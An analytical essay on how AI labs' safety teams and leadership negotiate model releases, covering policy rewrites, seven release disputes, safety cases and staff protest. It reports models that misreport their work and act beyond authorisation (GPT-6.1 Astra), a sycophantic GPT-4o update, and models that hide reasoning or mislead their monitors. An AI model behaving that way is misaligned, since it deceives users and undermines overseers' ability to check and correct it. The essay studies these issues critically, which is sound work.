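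The reasoning behind the clause is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's filters inconvenience its customers without stopping many attackers. But the rival might add safeguards a month later, or withdraw its model, and OpenAI's less protected model would still be available. And if every company had such a clause, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their rules.

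Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats from advanced technology, told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said competitive pressure really governs its decisions. The conditions on the clause partly address these criticisms, especially the promise to announce any adjustment. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, and it would make that judgment just after losing ground to a competitor.

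The clause also weakens the safety team's bargaining position. The team knows more than anyone about what OpenAI's model can do, but it has no special knowledge of a rival's safeguards or of how attackers would respond to them. Leadership could therefore accept all the team's test results and still argue for weaker safeguards. The 2021 comparison was supposed to prevent a moving baseline for the threshold, but the clause reintroduces one for the safeguards.

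The rewrite also dropped OpenAI's pre-release assessment of whether a model could manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI said it would deal with that risk through usage rules and monitoring. An AI safety researcher from outside the company, who spoke to Fortune anonymously, thought this was reasonable because persuasion is hard to test in advance. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad overall to see an update but objected that the company no longer required safety tests for fine-tuned models, which are versions of a model with extra training.

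Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies dropping risks "just as AI systems seem to be inching up" on them. The timing looks bad, because OpenAI wrote in the same document that it was on the cusp of systems that could create meaningful risks of severe harm. But companies learn most about a risk when their models approach it, so the timing alone can't show whether OpenAI dropped risks because it had learned more about them or because it gave in to pressure.

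### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards couldn't keep up with their abilities. The February 2026 version no longer commits Anthropic to pausing regardless of what others do. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a delay if it had a significant lead over its competitors and saw a serious risk of catastrophe.

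Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Kaplan, the co-founder who had overseen the policy, told Time magazine that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were racing ahead.

This is a serious argument, because a pause by one company lowers the total risk only if the others don't take its place. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. The promise was supposed to hold in situations where keeping it would be expensive, and Kydland and Prescott's work explains why the argument for dropping it would seem strongest then. If every company reasons this way, none will pause first.

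Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Encode, complained that Anthropic's new policy abandoned "unilateral commitments to slow or stop". This was one of a list of complaints about the company that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, including strict filters on biological questions and the delayed release of Mythos. thezvi accepts that these decisions cost Anthropic a lot, though he thinks outside circumstances forced some of them.

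Anthropic replaced part of its old promise with published goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives each goal a target date and a confidence level, and archives goals the company has completed or changed. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic aimed to find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such workarounds. It had moderate confidence of succeeding by 1 January 2027, and reported that it had finished on 6 October.

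That is an impressive result, and outsiders can check a dated goal more easily than a promise to keep risks acceptable. But a goal doesn't block a release. If Anthropic had missed the January date, it would have been embarrassed but could still have released its next model. The safety team now has a public schedule for its own work instead of a rule it could cite in a dispute.

Anthropic has since shown that it can delay training without a pledge. In November 2026, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, the company delayed its next pretraining run to improve the protection of its weights and its alignment standards first. Amodei described the decision as preventive, not a response to an incident, and said that Anthropic might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. The delay counts against the view that the company dropped its pledge because it would never slow down. But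 the delay is voluntary, and Anthropic's leadership can end it by declaring itself satisfied.

### From thresholds to safety cases

Under a threshold, testers usually have to show that a model is dangerous, whereas a safety case requires the people who want to go ahead to show that it is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sets the basic requirement that developers should be able to explain why their systems don't pose unacceptable risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) limits the argument to safety "in a given context", so a case for using a model inside the company wouldn't justify releasing it publicly.

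Anthropic already had a limited version of this requirement in 2025. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the company's demand for an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines extended the idea to RL training, though OpenAI admits that it can't yet make a case as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

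The documentation has to cover three kinds of safeguard. For alignment, staff have to show that training won't reward the model for cheating. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also suggested measuring how often models recognise that they are in a test, and setting limits that would block a run. For containment, staff use versions of the model from the current run to attack their own sandboxes and find weaknesses. For monitoring, they need a live system that catches most bad actions, alerts someone on call and can pause the run automatically.

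According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the research lead or a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the case for a training run, and each should be able to veto the run. For releases, nobody below OpenAI's chief executive can block a decision. The guidelines would therefore give the head of safety more power over a training run than over a release.

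The research leaders responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case and for any incidents, including in their performance reviews. Leaders whose bonus or promotion might depend on a sound safety case have a reason to ask the safety team for criticism early. If their reviews cover only the model's abilities, they may see the same criticism as an obstacle. However, making leaders answer for incidents could also encourage them to understate how serious those incidents were.

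thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists written dissents among the guidelines, along with "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that a run has gone wrong and work out why. He would like more people to have a veto, including the board and ordinary technical staff, so that the power doesn't sit at one level of management. He also worries about cases built on a list of risks, since nobody can list a danger they haven't thought of. Even a complete version of OpenAI's guidelines, in his view, wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

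The guidelines don't cover deployment, and OpenAI was still putting them into practice. In November 2026, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. If leadership enforces these requirements, unfinished tests will delay a model instead of leaving the safety team with nothing to report. That would be a large gain for the team, though leadership could still accept a weak argument to stay on schedule.

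Anthropic's August risk report shows what people would then argue about. It divides its argument about misaligned models into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Some supporting claims are only that a problem is "somewhat unlikely". The report also lists ways in which Anthropic could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. An evaluator can dispute one claim without proving that the model is dangerous, but the company still has to decide how many "somewhat unlikely" problems it can accept at once.

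OpenAI would like all leading developers to face a similar burden of proof. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in late 2026 that a company should show it has adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to pass an agreed limit, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026). Under common standards, a careful company wouldn't fall behind for taking precautions, so OpenAI would have much less reason to keep its clause about rivals.

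They suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is an exact number, unlike a standard such as "meaningful assistance". But Pachocki concedes that figures from different companies are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

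## What happened in the release disputes on record?

Seven release decisions have enough public information to compare what the safety side found or asked for with what it got. In three, the launch date or the product took priority. In two, the company held the model back, and in the other two it released the model with conditions. Five decisions involved OpenAI's models and two involved Anthropic's. Some may hardly have been disputes, because leadership may have agreed with the safety team from the start.

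### GPT-4 in India, 2022

Before OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group, it shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft to review AI systems ahead of release. In 2022 Microsoft wanted to test the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine. OpenAI advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead in India without the board's clearance, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which relays a New Yorker investigation.

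Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, has since confirmed part of this account in court. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she testified in *Musk v. Altman* that Microsoft deployed the model before the board had evaluated it. She didn't think this model was a huge risk, but she objected because the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". She worried that people who skip a review when little is at stake will skip it again later, whereas other safety staff might save their influence for a more dangerous model.

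Musk owns xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, so his lawyers had an obvious interest in testimony like this. But Campbell's testimony is easier to believe because she also conceded that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety is better than xAI's.

In a letter to Altman, members of Congress Warren and Trahan cite the test as evidence that OpenAI's leadership put profits before safety. They add that Microsoft denied the test had happened until a former OpenAI employee spoke out. If The New Yorker is right that OpenAI advised against the test, Warren and Trahan blame the wrong company. OpenAI's problem was that Microsoft could already run the model, so a review board could object to the test but had no practical way to stop it.

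The test was one of the warning signs that later led OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Tasha McCauley, a director at the time, testified that Altman hadn't told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT either, and that directors couldn't trust the information they received.

A second dispute also involved the Deployment Safety Board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had exempted a new model from the board's review. She said this was false. The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used her testimony to attack Altman's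 credibility. If her account is accurate, a leader can avoid a safety review by saying it isn't required, without having to overrule it.

Even a full review might not have caught many problems. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, Helen Toner, another former director, said in court that making AI models is closer to alchemy than to chemistry, and that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

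### GPT-4o, May 2024

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the original version of its Preparedness Framework. Safety staff wanted time to do the tests properly, but leadership had set a launch date in May, and the company invited employees to a launch party before testing began. The Washington Post reported in July 2024, in an article the Sun Journal republished, that testers squeezed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. The Post's account of the pressure comes from three anonymous people, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process."

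A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, gave the Post a more complicated story. He had realised in April that time would be tight, and he agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Murati. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Staff rehearsed for several weeks so that they could start testing as soon as they had the model. They booked human evaluators in different cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

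The fallback plan was a clever concession because it let leaders take a bad result seriously and still launch on schedule, though with an older model. Without it, they would have had to accept the risk or delay the launch. But the plan didn't help if the result was unclear, or if testers needed more than a week to find a danger.

Both sides agree that the tests took one week and that the schedule was too tight. The preparedness representative said a week was enough to complete them. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and held back some multimedia features at first to continue its safety work. None of the critics in the Post's report claims that leadership ignored a danger found in the tests. Employees had expected the model to pass and, like Campbell, were more concerned with defending the process than with warning about the model.

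OpenAI promised to allow more time for testing in future but did not say how many days. Two years later, outside testers were still complaining to Axios about short testing times.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The warning about a later version of GPT-4o was much vaguer. OpenAI had prepared an update that, among other changes, made more use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers told the company that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Leadership chose the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the update, which reached all users by 25 April.

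The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. These details come from OpenAI's own explanation, published on 2 May, in which it described the launch as "the wrong call". Companies seldom volunteer that they ignored their own testers, so the basic story is credible, but OpenAI didn't say who made the decision or how strongly the testers had objected.

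In Aghion and Tirole's terms, hard information outweighed the testers' soft information. OpenAI changed its rules to make this less likely. Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the user figures look good. Safety staff won this large gain because a launch had gone wrong in public, and there is no sign they could have negotiated it a month earlier.

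### Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025

Two months before OpenAI's flattering update, Anthropic delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days on uncertain evidence. A controlled trial had suggested that the model could help terrorists make biological weapons. Five members of Anthropic's frontier red team, which studies what Claude could do in the worst case, examined the data for hours but still couldn't tell whether the model was safe. This account comes from a summary of a Time magazine investigation by Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site.

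Leadership presumably wanted to keep to its schedule, but the account describes no argument about the delay. Some caution is sensible, because the account includes an interview with Logan Graham, who leads the red team, and it makes Anthropic look responsible. Still, if the company had invented a flattering story, it would probably have chosen a clearer ending than a team that couldn't interpret its own results.

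Anthropic released the model on 24 February with its ordinary safeguards. Three months later it gave Claude Opus 4 the stronger ASL-3 protections, because it could no longer rule out a similar danger.

The delay also cost little by later standards. Anthropic says its annualised revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, or less than $30 million every ten days, and the delay put only the new model's extra sales at risk. By the third quarter of 2026, the company's revenue was about $1.8 billion every ten days. A red team requesting the same delay now would be asking leadership to risk part of a sum more than 60 times as large. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, compared the company's situation to driving on a cliff road at 75 instead of 25.

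### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In internal tests, researchers found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and worse at staying within its authorisation. It didn't always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes with outside tools and services that might be unsafe. On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release the model. The Wall Street Journal broke the story after interviewing Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and Mint republished it.

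Jain described a trade-off behind the second problem. Users dislike a "lazy" model, OpenAI's term for one that gives up whenever it meets an obstacle. But a model that learns never to give up may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but Jain told CBS News that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

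Neither report describes a disagreement between Jain's staff and the executives who had planned the launch. There may not have been one, because a model that misreports its own work is also a bad product. A company that pays for an AI agent to update its accounts needs to know whether the agent updated them. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will cancel a model with faults like these, but weaker evidence that it would cancel one that customers loved.

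OpenAI still had a product to release a day after the cancellation, when it launched GPT-6.1 Sol at its annual developer conference. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes the model as nearly matching GPT-6 Astra, the flagship already on sale, at a fifth of the price per token (the small unit of text by which OpenAI charges). In the company's test results, reported in Mynavi News' *OpenAI「GPT-6.1 Sol」発表、Astraに迫る性能 標準API料金は5分の1* (2026), Sol equalled Astra on one programming benchmark at about a fifth of the cost. On a test of long tasks on a computer, it came within 2.1 percentage points of Astra at about a seventh of the cost.

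Leadership therefore gave up less than the word "cancelled" suggests. Missing the conference would have been the most visible consequence of the decision, but Sol allowed OpenAI to avoid it. Altman said users had been asking for a faster and cheaper Astra, which is roughly what they got. OpenAI also announced a much faster version of GPT-6 Astra and a new plan at $500 a month. Having a second product made it easier for leaders to accept bad news about the first, as the fallback plan for GPT-4o had.

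The comparison is limited because OpenAI measured Sol against GPT-6 Astra, not the cancelled model, which the Journal described as better than earlier models at writing and at finishing hard tasks on its own. Nobody outside the company knows how much revenue those improvements would have brought. GPT-6 Astra still leads on the scientific benchmark, with 68.1%, and OpenAI recommends it over Sol for especially difficult research. The company gave up some progress at the top of its range, where it competes most directly with Anthropic.

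OpenAI also claims that Sol obeys explicit restrictions and avoids unauthorised results more reliably than GPT-6 Sol, the version it had announced a week earlier. This suggests the trade-off Jain described isn't fixed, though the claim comes from OpenAI's own tests.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will keep using Astra's base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour.

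### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos discovered thousands of previously unknown security flaws on its own, a danger much easier to demonstrate than deception. According to The Next Web, Anthropic announced on 7 April that Mythos was too powerful for public release and limited it to selected partners.

Leadership presumably gave up some money and attention by not releasing the model generally. But Anthropic is the main source for this decision, and it has not described any internal argument. The restriction also had commercial advantages. Partners got early access to a tool that others couldn't buy, and the announcement advertised the model's capabilities to future customers. The safety reason could still be true, but these advantages mean that leadership gave up less than it would have by restricting a model with no such appeal.

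In June, Anthropic launched another powerful model, Fable, and someone found a jailbreak, a way to get round its safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, but stressed that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. Four days after the launch, and within about two months of the decision on Mythos, the US government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its most powerful models.

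### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

OpenAI's evaluations of Astra in early August showed large advances in programming and hacking. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company needed only a few days of results, together with expert assessments, to conclude that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. It concluded this on the evening of 6 August and published the conclusion the next day.

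Leadership wanted to release Astra and to use it in research in the meantime. It agreed to more testing and to pause any internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model on 3 September.

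OpenAI put Astra on sale two days after the evidence about the model got worse, but it had spent part of the 27 days since the first warning working on safeguards. Only trusted testers got the strongest hacking functions. For everyone else, OpenAI added safeguards that can interrupt a suspicious task. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex may ask the user to review a flagged action, while a flagged task in a customer's own software, connected through the API, just stops. The safeguards may also flag harmless work unrelated to security.

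Customers therefore bear part of the burden of this compromise, which may draw complaints like those that led Anthropic to loosen its filters. The safety team has to defend a condition like this long after the launch.

Almost all of this comes from OpenAI. In July, outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the models that broke into Hugging Face may already have reached a level at which OpenAI's own policy called for a pause. If they were right, OpenAI should have acted on those earlier models before it acted on Astra. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argues that without a pause in August even more researchers would have left OpenAI, which had already lost several senior safety staff. If he is right, the departures gave the remaining staff some leverage. This is plausible, but Freedman doesn't work at OpenAI, and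 Altman gave a different reason, writing that the company had always said it would act if abilities outpaced safety work.

Anthropic, by contrast, said in the same week that its most capable models didn't need a pause as long as people followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Toner thought OpenAI's pause was a good sign and that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard, however long that takes. Freedman warned that the time they take will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check a model's alignment from inside the company.

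### Why staged access is such a common compromise

Limiting access is a good compromise when a small part of the product causes most of the danger. In the earlier example of a 14-day delay, reducing the probability of an accident by five percentage points justified the cost for society but not for the company, so leaders who looked only at the company's finances would refuse the delay.

Suppose the model's hacking functions bring in 5% of the extra revenue but cause 80% of the expected harm. The company could launch on time and withhold only those functions for the 14 days.

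| Option | Cost to the company | Expected harm avoided | Company's share of that harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the whole model | $140 million | $500 million | $50 million |
| Withhold the hacking functions | $7 million | $400 million | $40 million |

The company gains $33 million from caution instead of losing $90 million. Society is also better off, because it keeps most of the protection and gets the rest of the product on time. A safety team can win this argument without new evidence, even if it would have lost the argument about the delay.

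Staged access also lets leaders announce a launch and lets the safety team watch real use before deciding whether to widen access. Neither side has to admit it was wrong, because a restriction can be temporary.

But the numbers depend on being able to separate the dangerous part. Hacking ability is fairly easy to separate, because a company can identify many of the people who have a good reason to use it. The faults of GPT-6.1 Astra are much harder to separate. A model that misreports its work might do so for an accountant as easily as for a security researcher, so limiting access to a short list of users would not have contained the problem. This may be why OpenAI cancelled that model but released GPT-6 Astra with conditions, although GPT-6 Astra had the more frightening abilities. The sycophancy in the 2025 update was also hard to separate, because it was part of how the model talked to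 everybody.

The limits also have to work. People got round a safeguard on Fable with a jailbreak. In another case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people who worked for outside vendors could use Anthropic's models without the biological weapons filters that protect the public versions. A setting meant for internal use switched off the filters and the logging, so nobody reviewed the conversations. Anthropic conceded in its own report that, before April 2026, a dangerous person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors. Few of the 50,000 probably had bad intentions, but a company that negotiates over a short list of outside partners should also count the people who already have access.

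Limiting customers' access to a model does not stop the company from running it internally. The Journal notes that many of the publicly known incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that the company never planned to release. Agreements about launch dates or trusted users could not have prevented those incidents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges the risks of developing and testing more capable models internally, and the pause on insecure work with Astra was an attempt to reduce them.

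Internal use is harder to bargain over because there is no launch day when the safety team can ask for something. Outsiders also struggle to get basic facts about it. The US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, and which internal systems a compromised model could reach. He complained that the company's reply in August 2026 didn't answer either question. Anthropic may have had security reasons for withholding some of this, but a count of incidents would have been less sensitive than a list of the systems a compromised model could reach.

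### What the seven cases leave out

The three cases that safety teams lost became public through former employees, anonymous sources, a lawsuit and a failure that millions of users could see. The other four became public mostly because companies announced them or discussed them with journalists. Critics tend to reveal rushed launches and companies tend to reveal careful ones, so these seven cases can't be used to estimate how often safety teams lose.

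Quiet concessions are probably the largest group of cases missing from the public record. The public learned about GPT-4o's fallback plan only because OpenAI was defending itself against a damaging story. Zico Kolter's testimony that his committee had formally requested two delays became public only because of Musk's lawsuit.

Some disputes have also never leaked. Staff who lost an argument may still work at the company, own its shares or hope to win the next one. This makes it risky to read a trend into the dates of the known cases. All three cases in which the product prevailed happened by April 2025, and all three from 2026 ended in a hold or a restriction. Companies may have become more careful as their models became more dangerous, or newer defeats may not be public yet. A former employee made the India test widely known only after about two years, and nobody testified about it for about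 four. If leadership overruled a safety team in the summer of 2026, the public might not hear of it until 2028 or later.

None of the seven cases comes from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. These companies may have had fewer disputes, or fewer people may have talked about them. Anonymous staff at OpenAI and Anthropic warned Axios about unreleased models, but their warnings don't establish that a safety team asked leadership to hold a particular model and was refused. Such a case remains unproven without a named witness, a document or confirmation from the company.

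### The seven cases in order

| Case | What the safety side found or asked for | What leadership wanted | What happened | Who says so | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | A review by the joint safety board first | Microsoft wanted a test in Bing; OpenAI reportedly advised against it | Microsoft ran the test without the review | Campbell under oath; The New Yorker; members of Congress | It added to the OpenAI board's distrust of Altman |
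| GPT-4o, May 2024 | More time for tests | A launch on the planned date in May | One week of tests, with an older version as a fallback | Three anonymous people; an OpenAI representative and a spokesperson | OpenAI promised more time in future |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | A possible danger of help with biological weapons | Presumably, a launch on schedule | A ten-day delay | Anthropic staff, through Time | Release with ordinary safeguards; stronger ones for Opus 4 in May |
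| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off | An update that users seemed to like | Release despite the doubts | OpenAI | Withdrawal began within days; behaviour problems can now block a launch |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Thousands of unknown security flaws found by the model | No known objection to limits | Access for selected partners only | Anthropic | Fable's launch in June, then US export controls |
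| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Critical hacking ability, at first only a possibility | A release, and use in research meanwhile | A pause on insecure internal work, then release with the strongest hacking functions restricted | OpenAI | Safeguards that may interrupt legitimate work |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | More deception, and actions beyond its authorisation | A launch in October | No release | OpenAI's head of safety systems | GPT-6.1 Sol came out a day later; OpenAI kept the base model |

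## What happens when the two sides cannot agree?

An employee who loses an argument over a release can accept the decision, keep arguing inside the company, go public or resign. Leadership can give way, wait for the objection to pass or dismiss the employee. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around 1 October 2026, and the two sides still disagree about why.

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them stay and complain longer than they otherwise would. Complaints have more influence if the organisation believes the people making them might leave.

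But exit can weaken voice. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which gave poor service even though lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service, and who would have complained the loudest, switched to lorries. The railways could do without their money because the government covered the losses. Similarly, if a safety team's most worried members resign, those who stay may object less.

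A researcher who thinks a model could cause a catastrophe is in just as much danger after she resigns, whereas a railway customer who leaves escapes the late trains. Hirschman concluded that people who cannot escape a problem by leaving are choosing between speaking from inside and speaking from outside. He also saw that they can always find a reason to stay, because the worse things get, the more harm there seems to be to prevent.

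### Arguing inside the company

Asking a manager for a change uses up less time and goodwill than the other options, and it can win practical concessions, such as the fallback plan for GPT-4o.

A less clear-cut example is a debate at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 about chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Safety staff read it to check what the model is trying to do. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that people at several AI companies were discussing new model designs that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, worked with colleagues on a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

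Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has since said publicly that he wants to prevent a race towards such models. Balesni therefore had an important ally on the principle, but he wanted an agreement between companies, which would be much stronger than a public statement.

Balesni's colleague Tomek Korbak, who worked with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, had a more specific request. He argued inside OpenAI that METR needed more access than it was going to get. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry, which gave each of them part of what they wanted.

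An employee who cannot resolve a disagreement with a manager can use a formal channel. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee report a suspected breach of the framework under the company's policy on raising concerns, and OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline in 2024. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff could report a breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a report about the officer's conduct could go to the board.

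These channels work best for reporting broken rules. OpenAI's framework sets no minimum testing time, so an evaluator who thinks a week of testing is too short may have no breach to report. There is little public evidence of how often staff use the channels or what their reports achieve.

Bypassing managers to go to the board can be riskier. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also claims the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, finds this credible. One disputed case can't show how OpenAI usually treats people who go to the board, but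 it could easily discourage others from doing so.

### Acting together

Employees can reduce their individual risk by acting as a group. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety cases at OpenAI, put the number of signatories at 1,386. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that 394 of them were OpenAI employees.

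Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8% to 10% of all employees at the leading AI companies, which would mean these companies employ roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people. Some of those who didn't sign probably disagreed with the letter, while others may have agreed but worried about their careers.

An employee risks little by signing a letter like "Pacing the Frontier", because a company would find it hard to dismiss hundreds of people for signing it. But the letter also put little pressure on leadership. It made a request, mostly to governments, and the signatories didn't threaten to stop work. In November 2023, by contrast, more than 90% of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman.

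The letter did spread an idea. By Korbak and colleagues' account, Wang coined "pacing" in this sense, and in September both Amodei and Altman endorsed it. Their endorsement is weak evidence that staff persuaded them, since both men had spoken about AI's dangers for years. A chief executive also gives up little by supporting a slowdown that would bind every competitor. OpenAI released Astra after the letter appeared and nine days before Altman backed pacing. A letter asking one company to hold back one model would have been a much harder test of what staff can win by acting together.

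### Going public

Employees can also talk to journalists. Anonymity may protect their jobs, but their employer may try to identify them, and readers can't judge how much they know. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026), several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

The sources described models that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some sources thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models altogether. They also debated whether companies should keep their most powerful models for internal use.

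Both companies replied that they might slow down for safety. Anthropic added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. Neither company denied having models it couldn't yet release safely. The lack of a denial fits both the staff's account and the companies' claim that they are willing to hold such models back.

Politicians responded quickly to the report. Casar wanted the public to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year to act, IBTimes UK reports. Statements like these could lead to hearings or a law, but too late to affect a launch planned for the next few weeks.

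In early trading that day, Anthropic's shares also fell below their offer price for the first time. Nobody has established that the Axios report caused the fall. Still, employees who own shares in their company may lose money if they successfully warn the public.

### Resigning

Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew wide attention, partly because he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But Lawfare reports that OpenAI dissolved his Superalignment team almost as soon as he and Sutskever left, so the departures also left safety staff with much less say inside the company.

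Fortune (2024) lists eight more departures from OpenAI by August, including co-founder John Schulman. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving. He could still contribute to the field, but he could no longer help OpenAI's remaining safety staff win an argument with leadership.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 may have achieved more. He told the Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in had shocked him, and he left days later with a public warning that some researchers saw a meaningful chance of AI wiping out humanity. The warning spread widely. According to NDTV, he left before his shares had vested, which made it harder to dismiss the warning as an attempt to raise their value.

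Amodei and Altman endorsed pacing soon after Coxon resigned. His resignation probably helped to bring the argument to a wider public, but the break-in, METR's report and the staff letter had all come before it, and the two chief executives might have endorsed pacing anyway.

David Robinson left OpenAI in October after three and a half years. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an essay for The Atlantic, he criticised OpenAI's reliance on "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems appear. He thought advanced AI needed safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation.

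Robinson asked AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields and, before building much more capable systems, to develop the science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Mint reports that the company also pointed to its work with external evaluators and to better monitoring during training. But Robinson had criticized the pace from one launch to the next, which a few pauses wouldn't necessarily change.

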